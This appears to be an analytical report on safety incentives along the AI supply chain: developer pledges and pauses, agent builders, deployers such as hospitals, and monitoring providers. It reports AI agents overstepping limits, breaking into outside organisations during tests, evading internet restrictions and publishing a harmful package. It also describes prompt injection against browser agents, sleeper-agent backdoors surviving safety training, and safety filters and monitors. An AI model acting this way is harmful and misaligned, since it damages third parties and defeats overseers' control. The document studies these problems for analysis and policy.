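In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities in its models. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that companies began to retreat from their pledges before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

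Anthropic's new condition fits what the race model predicts for a company with several close rivals. It also shows that the original pledge was a weak commitment device. A promise changes competitors' behaviour only if they expect the company to keep it even when doing so is against its interests, and Anthropic could rewrite its own policy.

The pauses that summer came after harm had already occurred. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". More than a thousand employees of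 leading developers also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Because employees can leave for a rival, their opinions give developers a private incentive as well as putting pressure on them.

The pause shows that OpenAI would give up some speed after its models had harmed another company, but the attack suggests it hadn't been spending enough on safety beforehand. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced another pause in September after an agent evaded the internet restrictions in a training run. That response came closer to prevention because OpenAI acted before the escape became another attack of the same size.

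Anthropic also acted after incidents in which its own models broke into outside organisations during tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The Indian Express reports that, according to the company's public prospectus, Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. These were real sacrifices, but the company had its own reasons to make them. Security protects its models from theft, and its customers want reliability and privacy. The number of engineers therefore doesn't show how much Anthropic would spend to protect people who aren't its customers.

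OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that private incentives can work before harm occurs. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Two months earlier, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, had said that developers were planning to release systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe, but OpenAI held this one back.

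Customers would also have noticed the fault. A clinic would soon abandon an assistant that ordered tests without permission, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. After a summer of incidents, it also had more to fear from another public failure than usual. And it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so waiting meant giving up an improvement to its product but not all its income from the latest models.

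In its most recent statements, Anthropic separates the safety measures it will take alone from those it won't. In the public prospectus, it says it will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, Mowshowitz reports. It released Opus 5.5 in September, the same month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. This is consistent with the race model, in which a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have attached similar conditions to their support for a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these pauses would begin only if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that each could verify.

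## Evidence on scaffolding builders

The scaffolding builder decides what the finished product may do, however carefully the developer tests the underlying model. A builder that relies on the developer's safety work might take too little care over this decision. Public evidence shows that most builders disclose little about safety, but there is much less evidence about why.

### What only the builder decides

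The software company chooses the clinic assistant's tools, sets the permissions for each one, and decides when a doctor must give approval. For example, it might let the assistant read old test results but not change them. It also decides what the assistant remembers between consultations, and a careless choice could put one patient's allergy in another's note.

Products differ widely on these points. ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval before sensitive steps such as paying for a purchase, according to Staufer and colleagues, and it runs in a virtual computer with limited network access. Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity, has no such approval steps and works on its own once the user sets a task. Of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, five give users no easy way to intervene before the task is finished. Six can start work when an email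 arrives or a database changes, and run without human involvement.

If an agent takes 60 steps and the user spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take ten minutes, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save. A builder can therefore sell a more convenient product by removing approvals, but some of the added risk falls on people who never chose it, such as the recipients of a mistaken email.

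### What builders disclose about safety testing

Staufer and colleagues chose the 30 agents in the Index from 95 candidates. They kept those that the public could use for general tasks with little supervision and that had either many users or a prominent company behind them. Twelve are chat products, five are browser agents and 13 are enterprise platforms, on which businesses set up agents for their own work. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and demonstrations, but did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The results describe the products as of the end of 2025.

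| What the public record contains | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A bug bounty or another way to report flaws | 18 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine that contains the agent | 9 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |

The four agents with their own safety evaluations are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train the model inside the agent, so no company in the sample that builds on someone else's model had published a comparable evaluation. Staufer and colleagues don't count how many agents rely on the model developer's evaluations, but they report that most chat agents rely on documentation of the underlying model. Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or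 Gemini, so three developers tested the models that most of the sample uses.

Free-riding would produce this pattern, because a company that both trains the model and builds the agent can't leave the testing to an upstream developer. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more money, larger safety teams and more public attention than a typical builder, and any of these could explain why they publish more.

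The developer's tests can't fully replace the builder's. A developer can check whether its model refuses a harmful request, but it can't check the clinic assistant's access to the ordering system, because the builder adds that access later. Staufer and colleagues argue that evaluations should cover the tools an agent uses, and that documentation of the model alone may falsely reassure buyers.

Builders do pay for assurance about data security. Enterprise platforms mostly define safety as data security and compliance with standards such as SOC 2, which is used to audit how a company protects its customers' data. Only five of the 30 agents have no compliance standard on record. A business customer can ask for a certificate before signing a contract, and has reason to because its own data is at risk. Model developers likewise had more reason to prevent harm to customers than to outsiders.

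As with the developers' safety grades, a lack of published safety results doesn't prove that nobody tested the product. But nine builders published capability results, often without any safety results, so at least some of them can run tests and publish what they find. Capability tests are easier in one respect, because a builder can often use an existing benchmark but may have to design a safety test around its own tools.

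*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, also found ample information about what agents could do and little about safety. The second edition uses stricter criteria and covers fewer products in greater depth, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure has improved.

### Safety work that builders leave to customers

Consumer products tend to have protection built in. Eight agents in the Index limit what their tools may do, and seven have defences against malicious instructions. Platforms where customers design their own agents usually offer protection as an option. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit provide guardrail modules that customers can add, but little information about what protects an agent without them. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe how to set up guardrails but don't describe a sandbox or other containment.

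OpenAI appears in both groups. It evaluated ChatGPT Agent as a complete product, but with AgentKit it leaves much of the protection to the customer. A company that both trains the model and builds the scaffolding can therefore still be tempted to leave safety work to the next company in the chain.

Platforms have a good reason to leave some choices to the customer, because they don't know what kind of business each customer runs. Requiring approval before every outgoing message may suit a bank but make a newsletter service useless. Platforms can still turn protection on by default, rather than relying on customers to add it, and let those who understand the risk turn it off, as HubSpot does with approvals in Breeze.

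Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four agents that act without supervision: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Twelve of the 30 agents they studied either don't let users monitor usage or notify them only when they reach their usage limit. A clinic can hardly check how a product behaves if the builder provides no record of what it does.

### Flaws in tools and connectors

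Eight of the 30 agents have had known security incidents or reported concerns. These are concentrated in browser agents and involve *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In 2025, security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet could follow commands written on a malicious page, and that a specially written web address could make it leak data from services the user had connected. Perplexity has relevant expertise, having published research on defences against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

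Incident counts are a poor measure of a builder's safety effort. Claude Code is among the eight agents with incidents, but it is also the only agent for which the researchers found information on all eight of the Index's safety topics. Popular products attract more people looking for flaws, and open companies give them more information to use. How quickly a builder fixes a flaw after learning of it would be a better measure.

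Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. MCP saves builders from writing a separate connector for every tool, but each builder still has to decide whether to ask the user before a tool runs and which files or accounts the tool can reach. One builder's bad decisions may limit how safe the whole system is for others. Only nine of the 30 agents have a documented sandbox, so at least 11 of the 20 that support MCP don't have one documented.

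Builders also use software and models from public collections. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which studies how models with security flaws spread into other software. It cites earlier research showing that projects built on language models often depend on software packages with known vulnerabilities.

The same paper cites a finding that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, so a builder that ignores a public warning may not know that the warning applies to its product, even if ignoring it looks like low effort. Keeping an inventory of components would solve that problem, and a builder can do this without help from the model developer.

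### How adaptation changes the developer's safety work

Many builders also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on their own examples. The software company might use a few thousand good medical notes. In the shared-revenue game, such work can only add to the developer's safety. But research since 2022 has shown that fine-tuning can undo a fairness constraint or bring back knowledge that a developer had made a model forget.

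A more recent survey, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), extends the concern to safety training in general. It reports that fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety behaviour, whether the fine-tuning is harmful or seems benign. A builder could therefore damage the developer's work without intending to. This is one reason some researchers propose rules for companies that modify models, as in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*.

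Bad behaviour can be harder to remove. The survey cites Sleeper Agents, an experiment in which researchers trained hidden behaviours into a model and found that they survived later safety training. Ordinary flaws may be easier to correct than planted ones, but a builder still shouldn't assume that its own training can repair what the developer missed.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines the loss of safety in publicly released fine-tuned models. It typically selects three or four fine-tuned versions of each of several popular base models, including versions for coding, tool calling and cybersecurity. Organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training, so the damage one builder causes can spread to others.

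However, the selection also includes models whose makers trained them on harmful data or deliberately removed their refusals, and it isn't random, because it favours well-documented models. An average over the whole group would therefore mix careless and deliberate losses of safety, and couldn't show how much safety a typical builder loses.

The paper also proposes a patch that builders could apply after fine-tuning without further training, though it doesn't claim perfect recovery. Such cheap repairs would make it harder to blame neglect on a lack of money or skill. A builder would still have to test the result, because the developer's published evaluations were run on the model before the builder fine-tuned it.

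Adding tools doesn't change the model itself, but it makes each failure more harmful. A failure rate that was acceptable in conversation may be far too high for an assistant that can order blood tests.

### Whether an upstream constraint survives

A developer deciding how much to invest would want to know how much of its work will survive adaptation. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, study this with a mathematical model and an experiment. In the mathematical model, the base model computes several internal features of an input x, written φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

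f(x) = w₁ · φ₁(x) + w₂ · φ₂(x) + …

Fine-tuning keeps the features but replaces the weights w with new weights r. The developer has trained the base model so that one attribute of the input, such as a person's sex, has almost no influence on the output. Call the influence that remains ε_p in the base model and ε_v (epsilon) in the fine-tuned one. The downstream company has a goal of its own, which is to keep the influence of a second attribute down to η_v (eta). Hopkins, Cen and colleagues prove that

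(ε_v / ε_p) · C ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · D

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and C and D depend on the features and weights involved. Nothing forces ε_v to stay as small as ε_p, so the downstream company can undo the developer's constraint. But undoing it requires larger weights, and the company's own goal limits how large they can be.

An invented example with a single feature shows the conflict. Suppose the clinic uses software that scores patients' messages by urgency, and the feature has a weight of 1. At that weight, the patient's sex changes the score by 0.02, because the developer has limited its influence, and poor spelling changes it by 0.03. The software company wants sex to count for 0.06, since the condition it deals with is more dangerous for women. It must triple the weight to do this, which also raises the influence of spelling to 0.09. If the company will accept no more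 than 0.05 for spelling, the weight can't exceed about 1.67, and sex can't count for more than about 0.033. Real models have many features, so a company has more weights to adjust, but it may face the same kind of trade-off.

The experiment used more than 10,000 image classifiers trained to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds appear more often in front of water, so a classifier can rely on the background instead of the bird. The researchers trained base models with penalties of varying strength for relying on the background, then fine-tuned them with further penalties and measured accuracy and fairness. The stronger the penalty on the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost in reaching a given level of fairness. The base-model penalty affected this trade-off more than the choice of fine-tuning penalty did.

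So a downstream company can lose the protection a developer built in and still be left with part of the performance loss it caused. If the result holds for safety training, Tsoy's formula, which adds the developer's effort to the builder's, overstates what some adapted products gain.

It is uncertain whether this result holds for language models, because the experiments used small classifiers, applied a fairness constraint, and fine-tuned only the final layer. A builder that retrains more of a language model can change the features as well as the weights, and might remove both the protection and its downside.

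### Free-riding or something else

Builders may do little about safety for reasons other than free-riding. They may lack the skill to test an agent, the information to decide what to test, or the access to inspect a rented model.

Some scaffolding builders may not see safety as their job. In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers about responsibility in the AI supply chain. According to Cen and colleagues' summary of the study, dividing a system into modules can diffuse responsibility, so that people accept it only for the parts they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere. For example, an engineer who writes the connector to the ordering system might make sure that orders arrive correctly, but regard an invented order as a problem with the model rather than with their own work.

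This differs from free-riding because the engineer doesn't need to believe that anyone else is dealing with the invented orders. It also calls for a different remedy, since raising the builder's stake in the product may change little if no employee is assigned to test how the parts work together. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes a similar outcome at the level of whole companies, where assumptions of minimal responsibility developed without anyone planning them and benefit the more powerful parties.

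Lack of information is an obstacle because a builder that can't trace a failure can't easily tell whether its own work would prevent the next one. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that when a finished product discriminates, it is often unclear whether the cause is the original model, a later modification or misuse. Auditors may not help, because they tend to evaluate either the model or the finished application and miss how the components interact, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026).

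The first half of *AI Supply Chains* shows how limited access to models can make explanations of decisions less accurate. It considers an employer that must explain a hiring decision made with tools from several suppliers. The employer can examine only its own model, so it combines its explanation with its suppliers' explanations, each of which contains some error. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues prove that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

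Suppose the first company's explanation has an error of 1, and each later company multiplies the error it receives by 1.5 and adds 1 of its own. The error is 2.5 after two companies, 4.75 after three and about 8.1 after four. In simulations with small neural networks, explanations assembled along the chain also misdirected rejected people, so they would have had to change more to get a different decision. A company could avoid relying on its suppliers' explanations by querying their models directly, but this can take hundreds or thousands of queries and multiply its bill for using the models.

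These obstacles do not explain every gap. A builder can document a stop button, keep a log or turn on approvals by default without access to the model's internals and with little specialist skill. The absence of these steps is therefore better evidence of low effort than the absence of a full safety evaluation. But low effort is not necessarily free-riding, because the builder may expect no customer to pay for the work, whatever the developer does.

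To demonstrate free-riding, a study would have to show that builders did less safety work because the developer had done more. The Index describes each agent at only one time, so it can't show this. The fine-tuning studies measure how adaptation changes a model, not what the builder spent or why. Widder and Nafus's interviews cover how engineers understand their responsibilities, but don't compare their work before and after a model became safer.

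When a developer releases a safer version of a model, researchers could check whether the products that run on it start requiring fewer approvals or undergo less testing than similar products that run on other models. Tsoy's game predicts that builders that add just enough safety to reach a fixed total would cut their own safety work by as much as the developer's improvement was worth to them. The simple version of the shared-revenue game predicts that they would keep adding the same amount if the revenue split stayed the same.

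The researchers would also have to measure failures in the finished products. If builders did less safety work and failures stayed level, the builders would only have stopped duplicating the developer's work. If failures rose, the builders would have relied on the safer model for protection it didn't provide.

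## Evidence on deployers

The clinic is the last organisation in the chain that can catch an error the developer and the software company have missed. It also knows things they don't, such as how ill its patients are and what happens to them when a note is wrong. Good surveys now show how often some deployers check the AI they use, but they provide little evidence on whether deployers check less because they trust their vendors.

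### What the deployer has to find out for itself

A model that worked well for its vendor may do badly elsewhere. Epic, the leading US supplier of hospital records software, offered a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, the model scored 0.63 in outside evaluation, far below the advertised performance. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

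Even a model that works equally well everywhere can be less useful in some hospitals. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of patients who have sepsis and 10 percent of those who don't. If one patient in ten has sepsis, 47 percent of the model's alarms are correct. If only one in fifty has it, that falls to 14 percent, and nurses may start to ignore the alarms. The vendor can't calculate the share of correct alarms at a hospital without that hospital's own data.

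The deployer has to decide whether to use AI, review its output, keep logs, and respond when a patient or customer reports harm.

### What hospitals check

The most detailed surveys cover US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2024 survey that 2,253 hospitals answered, about half of those invited. The survey asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated with their own data. These models estimate risks, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital, and don't generate text. The table covers the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive models.

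| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Very few hospitals reported checking none of their models. Many more didn't know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. A clinical committee may have been checking models without that person's knowledge. The share of hospitals checking all or most of their models had also risen since 2023, when it was 63 percent for accuracy and 44 percent for bias.

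When asked who was accountable for evaluating models, only 3 percent of hospitals selected none of the listed people or committees, while three quarters selected more than one and a quarter selected four. Chang and colleagues compare this shared accountability with that in banks, where operating staff, risk managers and internal auditors act as successive lines of defence. But sharing accountability could also lead to free-riding inside the hospital, if the AI committee and the head of department each expect the other to evaluate the models.

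*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same survey to count how many checks each hospital did. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 47 percent did all three checks on most or all of them, and 33 percent did none of the checks that widely. Hospitals that evaluated thoroughly were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year than to be using it already. Careful hospitals may have waited, or their records vendors may have offered the tools later.

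*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that the share of hospitals with generative AI built into their records system rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025. In 2025, 73 percent used AI to draft notes from consultations. The study covered which tools hospitals used and where the tools came from, but not how hospitals tested them, so the figures on checking describe older, predictive AI. A hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, but to check a drafted note it usually needs a recording or someone who was in the room.

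*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI note-taker. Of these users, 32 percent saw errors often or always, and 14 percent reported errors with significant or critical implications. Only 63 percent routinely asked patients for consent, a step that takes little effort and that no other layer can take for them.

### Surveys of other businesses

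Outside hospitals, the official figures are less specific. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31 percent of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24 percent of those had cybersecurity measures for AI risks. The share could be higher among businesses already using AI, since those only considering it may not need such measures yet. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that 25 percent of businesses in the survey had a formal incident response plan and 31 percent made a board member responsible for cybersecurity. Those figures cover cybersecurity in general, but a company with no incident plan at all probably has none for its AI.

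*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) instead examines AI failures recorded from 2020 to 2026. For 77 percent of these incidents, it finds no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act describes. This is weak evidence of how many deployers monitor their systems, because companies often don't publish what they do and successful monitoring may prevent an incident from reaching the database. The study also finds 87.5 percent compliance when internal monitoring detected the incident, against 5.3 percent when outsiders detected it. That comparison is partly circular, since detecting a problem through monitoring is itself evidence of monitoring.

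Gallagher, an insurance broker, surveyed 200 UK business leaders in 2026 and found that 49 percent had introduced AI in parts of their business. Recamara's *UK businesses bullish on AI* reports that formal governance and the transfer of risk lagged behind adoption. Gallagher has an interest in this finding because it earns money when companies transfer risk to insurers. Its sample also seems unusual, since Technopolis Group, which worked on a government survey of 3,500 UK businesses in early 2025, found that only 16 percent used AI. Growth in AI use may explain some of the difference, but Gallagher's leaders probably also come from companies that are larger or keener on AI. An industry survey in Digitalisation World's *AI trust fails to keep pace with rate of adoption* found that 40 percent of companies had no formal AI policies or governance frameworks. The other 60 percent aren't necessarily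 spending much on safety, because a policy costs little to write.

The hospital survey's questions on AI also leave out budgets and staff hours, so a hospital that ran one quick test on each model gives the same answer as one that employs a team to test them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has more revealing questions for an organisation's leaders, including who is monitoring the system and what would make them shut it down.

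### What happened to human review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records of what its employees did, which are better evidence than survey answers. The company gave its engineers AI coding tools with no spending limit. It is the deployer here, and the businesses that use its software depend on its checks.

In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

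| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, although He and colleagues' main estimate of the effect of AI itself is smaller, at 1.46-fold. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

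Humans reviewed more pull requests after the target than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew faster. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that a human reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, the number with a written comment from 39 to about 65, and the number that no human reviewed from 11 to about 99. Most of the extra work for reviewers went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer.

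Over the same period, the quality measures barely moved. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging a change written with AI, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the next week or two than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

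An invented example shows how much they could miss. Suppose one change in 100 has a serious flaw that takes months to surface, a reviewer who writes a comment catches half of these flaws, and no other check catches any. Before the target, about 8 flaws get through in every 1,000 changes. Afterwards, there are 3,100 changes and about 28 flaws get through. If developers notice and undo a tenth of the flaws quickly, the share of changes that undo an earlier change rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. That rise would be too small to notice in the data, even though customers now face more than three times as many hidden flaws. Most of the increase in flaws comes from the larger number of changes rather than from thinner review.

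The company may still have made a sensible choice. If the automated reviewers catch most of the defects a tired colleague would, replacing some human review with them saves time with little loss of safety. He and colleagues have no direct measure of how many defects either kind of review caught, and they can't say what review would have looked like without AI. They also studied a single company, whose enthusiasm for AI made it an unusually favourable case.

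The company's monthly spending on one of its coding tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while its target counted only merged changes. It looks more like the company neglected a cost it wasn't measuring than that it relied on another company's safety work. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI's suggestions may start to approve them without checking, and leave it to the deployer to prevent this through training and procedures.

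A deployer can test whether its reviewers are checking the AI's work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests auditing officials at random to find those who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them, and counting how often each official rejects one. A low rejection rate could also mean that the AI's recommendations are good, so a clinic would learn more by occasionally inserting a known error into a draft its doctor reviews, and removing the error if the doctor misses it.

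*Beyond Time Saved* recommends that doctors write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before looking at the AI's draft. A doctor with 25 patients a day would do this once or twice a day. If each version took four minutes, this would take an average of five minutes a day, compared with 25 minutes to read every draft carefully in the earlier example. Sampling can reveal that the assistant keeps leaving something out, but it won't catch an invented blood test in a note that wasn't sampled.

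### When the deployer pays for an error

In some cases the deployer does bear the loss, as Air Canada did in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, excluded requests made after travel.

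Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website chatbot told customers. A tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't mention a chatbot supplier, so it doesn't show whether a deployer could recover such a loss from one.

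An award this small gives a company little reason to test its chatbot. If testing cost C$20,000, the airline would have to avoid about 25 such awards to cover it. If only one misled customer in 50 made a claim, 25 awards would correspond to 1,250 misled customers. Bad publicity could cost far more than the award, but that cost is harder to measure, and a single famous case doesn't show how often such publicity occurs.

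### Do deployers rely on their vendors?

Competition can lead deployers to spend more on safety than is best for their industry, as in Tsoy's game, and fear of a scandal could raise their spending further. They might instead spend too little because they accept the vendor's assurances.

The evidence that deployers invest in safety to protect their reputations is weak. In the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, only 5 percent of businesses that had suffered a breach reported losing revenue or share value, up from 2 percent. Most breaches involved phishing, and many were probably minor, so a serious AI failure might cost more. But a company that watched its competitors suffer breaches would see few of those competitors lose business.

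The hospital survey allows a rough comparison of how much hospitals rely on vendors. If hospitals trusted the company that supplies their records system, those using its AI models should do fewer checks of their own. Chang and colleagues report the use of these models and the rate of checking for different groups of hospitals in 2024. The last three columns give the share that checked all or most of their models.

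| Hospitals | Use the records vendor's models | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 59% | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| For-profit | 25% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Nonprofit | 89% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Part of a hospital group | 79% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 82% | 41% | 31% | 38% |

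The simple prediction is that hospitals check less when they use their records vendor's models more. The leading vendor's customers contradict this, because they use its models more and also check more. For-profit hospitals fit the prediction, since they use their vendor's models least and check most. But 79 percent of for-profit hospitals use models from other outside companies, and they could have accepted those companies' assurances too.

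Comparing independent hospitals with those in a group is more informative. Both use their records vendors' models at nearly the same rate, but hospitals in a group are almost twice as likely to check accuracy. A group can test a model once and share the results among its hospitals, and it can afford specialists. Money and skill therefore seem to explain more of this gap than trust in the vendor does, although hospitals in groups also differ in other ways, such as being more likely to build models themselves.

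Lack of time matters too. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, some clinicians said that hospital trials of AI note-takers ended before they could assess the tools properly. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of research on how industry tries to use AI responsibly, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) also find limited training and uneven support from employers. A deployer in this position may depend on its vendor's claims without particularly trusting them.

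### A study that could decide it

Reed and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals relied too heavily on AI. No published experiment appears to test whether an organisation reduces its own checks when a vendor assures it that a product is safe. The maker of the clinic's assistant could run such an experiment when it introduces a safer version that it can't give to every clinic at once.

The experiment would randomly assign clinics to three groups. One would keep the old version for a few months, one would get the new version without being told about the safety improvement, and one would get the new version with the vendor's test results. Researchers would measure how long doctors spent on each draft, how many planted errors they caught and how many real errors stayed in the signed notes.

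If only the doctors who had seen the test results checked less, the assurance would be responsible. If both groups with the new version checked less, they would be responding to the better drafts. To see whether checking less did harm, the researchers would compare the real errors left in these doctors' signed notes with those in the group that kept the old version.

Even this wouldn't show whether clinics spend too much or too little, because that depends on what an error costs and who pays. Suppose a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, and spending an extra half minute reading each draft note catches one more serious error per 1,000 notes. Catching each extra error then costs the clinic $1,250. If a missed error costs the clinic $500 and the patient another $2,000, the clinic will skip the extra reading, although the patient's loss alone would justify it. If a scandal raised the clinic's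 expected cost per missed error to $3,000, the clinic would pay for the extra reading even without a rule requiring it.

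## Monitoring and evaluation providers

A clinic whose doctors don't have time to check its AI assistant's drafts can pay another company to do it. Developers also buy checks, often before they release a model. These checks can harm people who had no part in the purchase. In 2026, models from four developers broke into outside organisations' computers during tests that a single provider, Irregular, ran for those developers.

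### What providers sell and what filters cost

A *filter* checks requests to a model, or its answers, and blocks those that look harmful. Companies that host a model usually supply filters with it. Models that run on a customer's own machine generally come without them, as McWherter points out in *Safeguarding AI*, and nobody but the customer can see misuse there. A software company that downloads a model therefore has to find its own filter, such as the free one from Meta that HubSpot uses.

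Other providers watch what an agent does, test models before release, or audit the developer itself. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Irregular builds simulated computer networks that models attack, so that developers can learn how dangerous the models are. According to ComplexDiscovery, a news site on legal technology, Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it raised $80 million in 2025. Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied test scenarios than it could build alone.

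Sometimes people other than the buyer benefit most from a check. The monitor that compares drafts with transcripts protects the clinic and its patients. But a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons mostly protects people who aren't customers, while ordinary customers put up with its mistakes and pay for the computing it uses.

Anthropic has published figures for its own filters of this kind, the Constitutional Classifiers. In 2025 it reported that they added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse another 0.38 percent of users' requests. In January 2026 it described a newer version, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. This version used a fortieth of the computing that the second classifier would have needed to check everything, and its refusal rate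 was 0.05 percent. At these rates, a million harmless requests would lead to 3,800 wrong refusals with the earlier version and 500 with the newer one.

Suppose an expensive classifier adds 25 percent to the cost of an exchange, and a cheap one adds 0.5 percent. If the cheap one checks every exchange and sends one in 50 to the expensive one, the average added cost is 0.5 + 25/50, or 1 percent, instead of 25 percent. Every user waits if the filter has to check the whole answer before showing it. Checking the answer as the model writes it nearly removes the wait, but users may then see part of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

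All of these figures come from the company that built the filters. A buyer choosing between two vendors would want a third party to run both filters on the same requests, preferably ones that neither vendor has seen. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST started a testbed that evaluates models on data it keeps from their developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same method would work for filters.

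### The test incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models found real systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

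Three organisations suffered break-ins. At one, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of data. Another was a security company. The model had published a harmful software package, and one of the company's systems was among the 15 that ran it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

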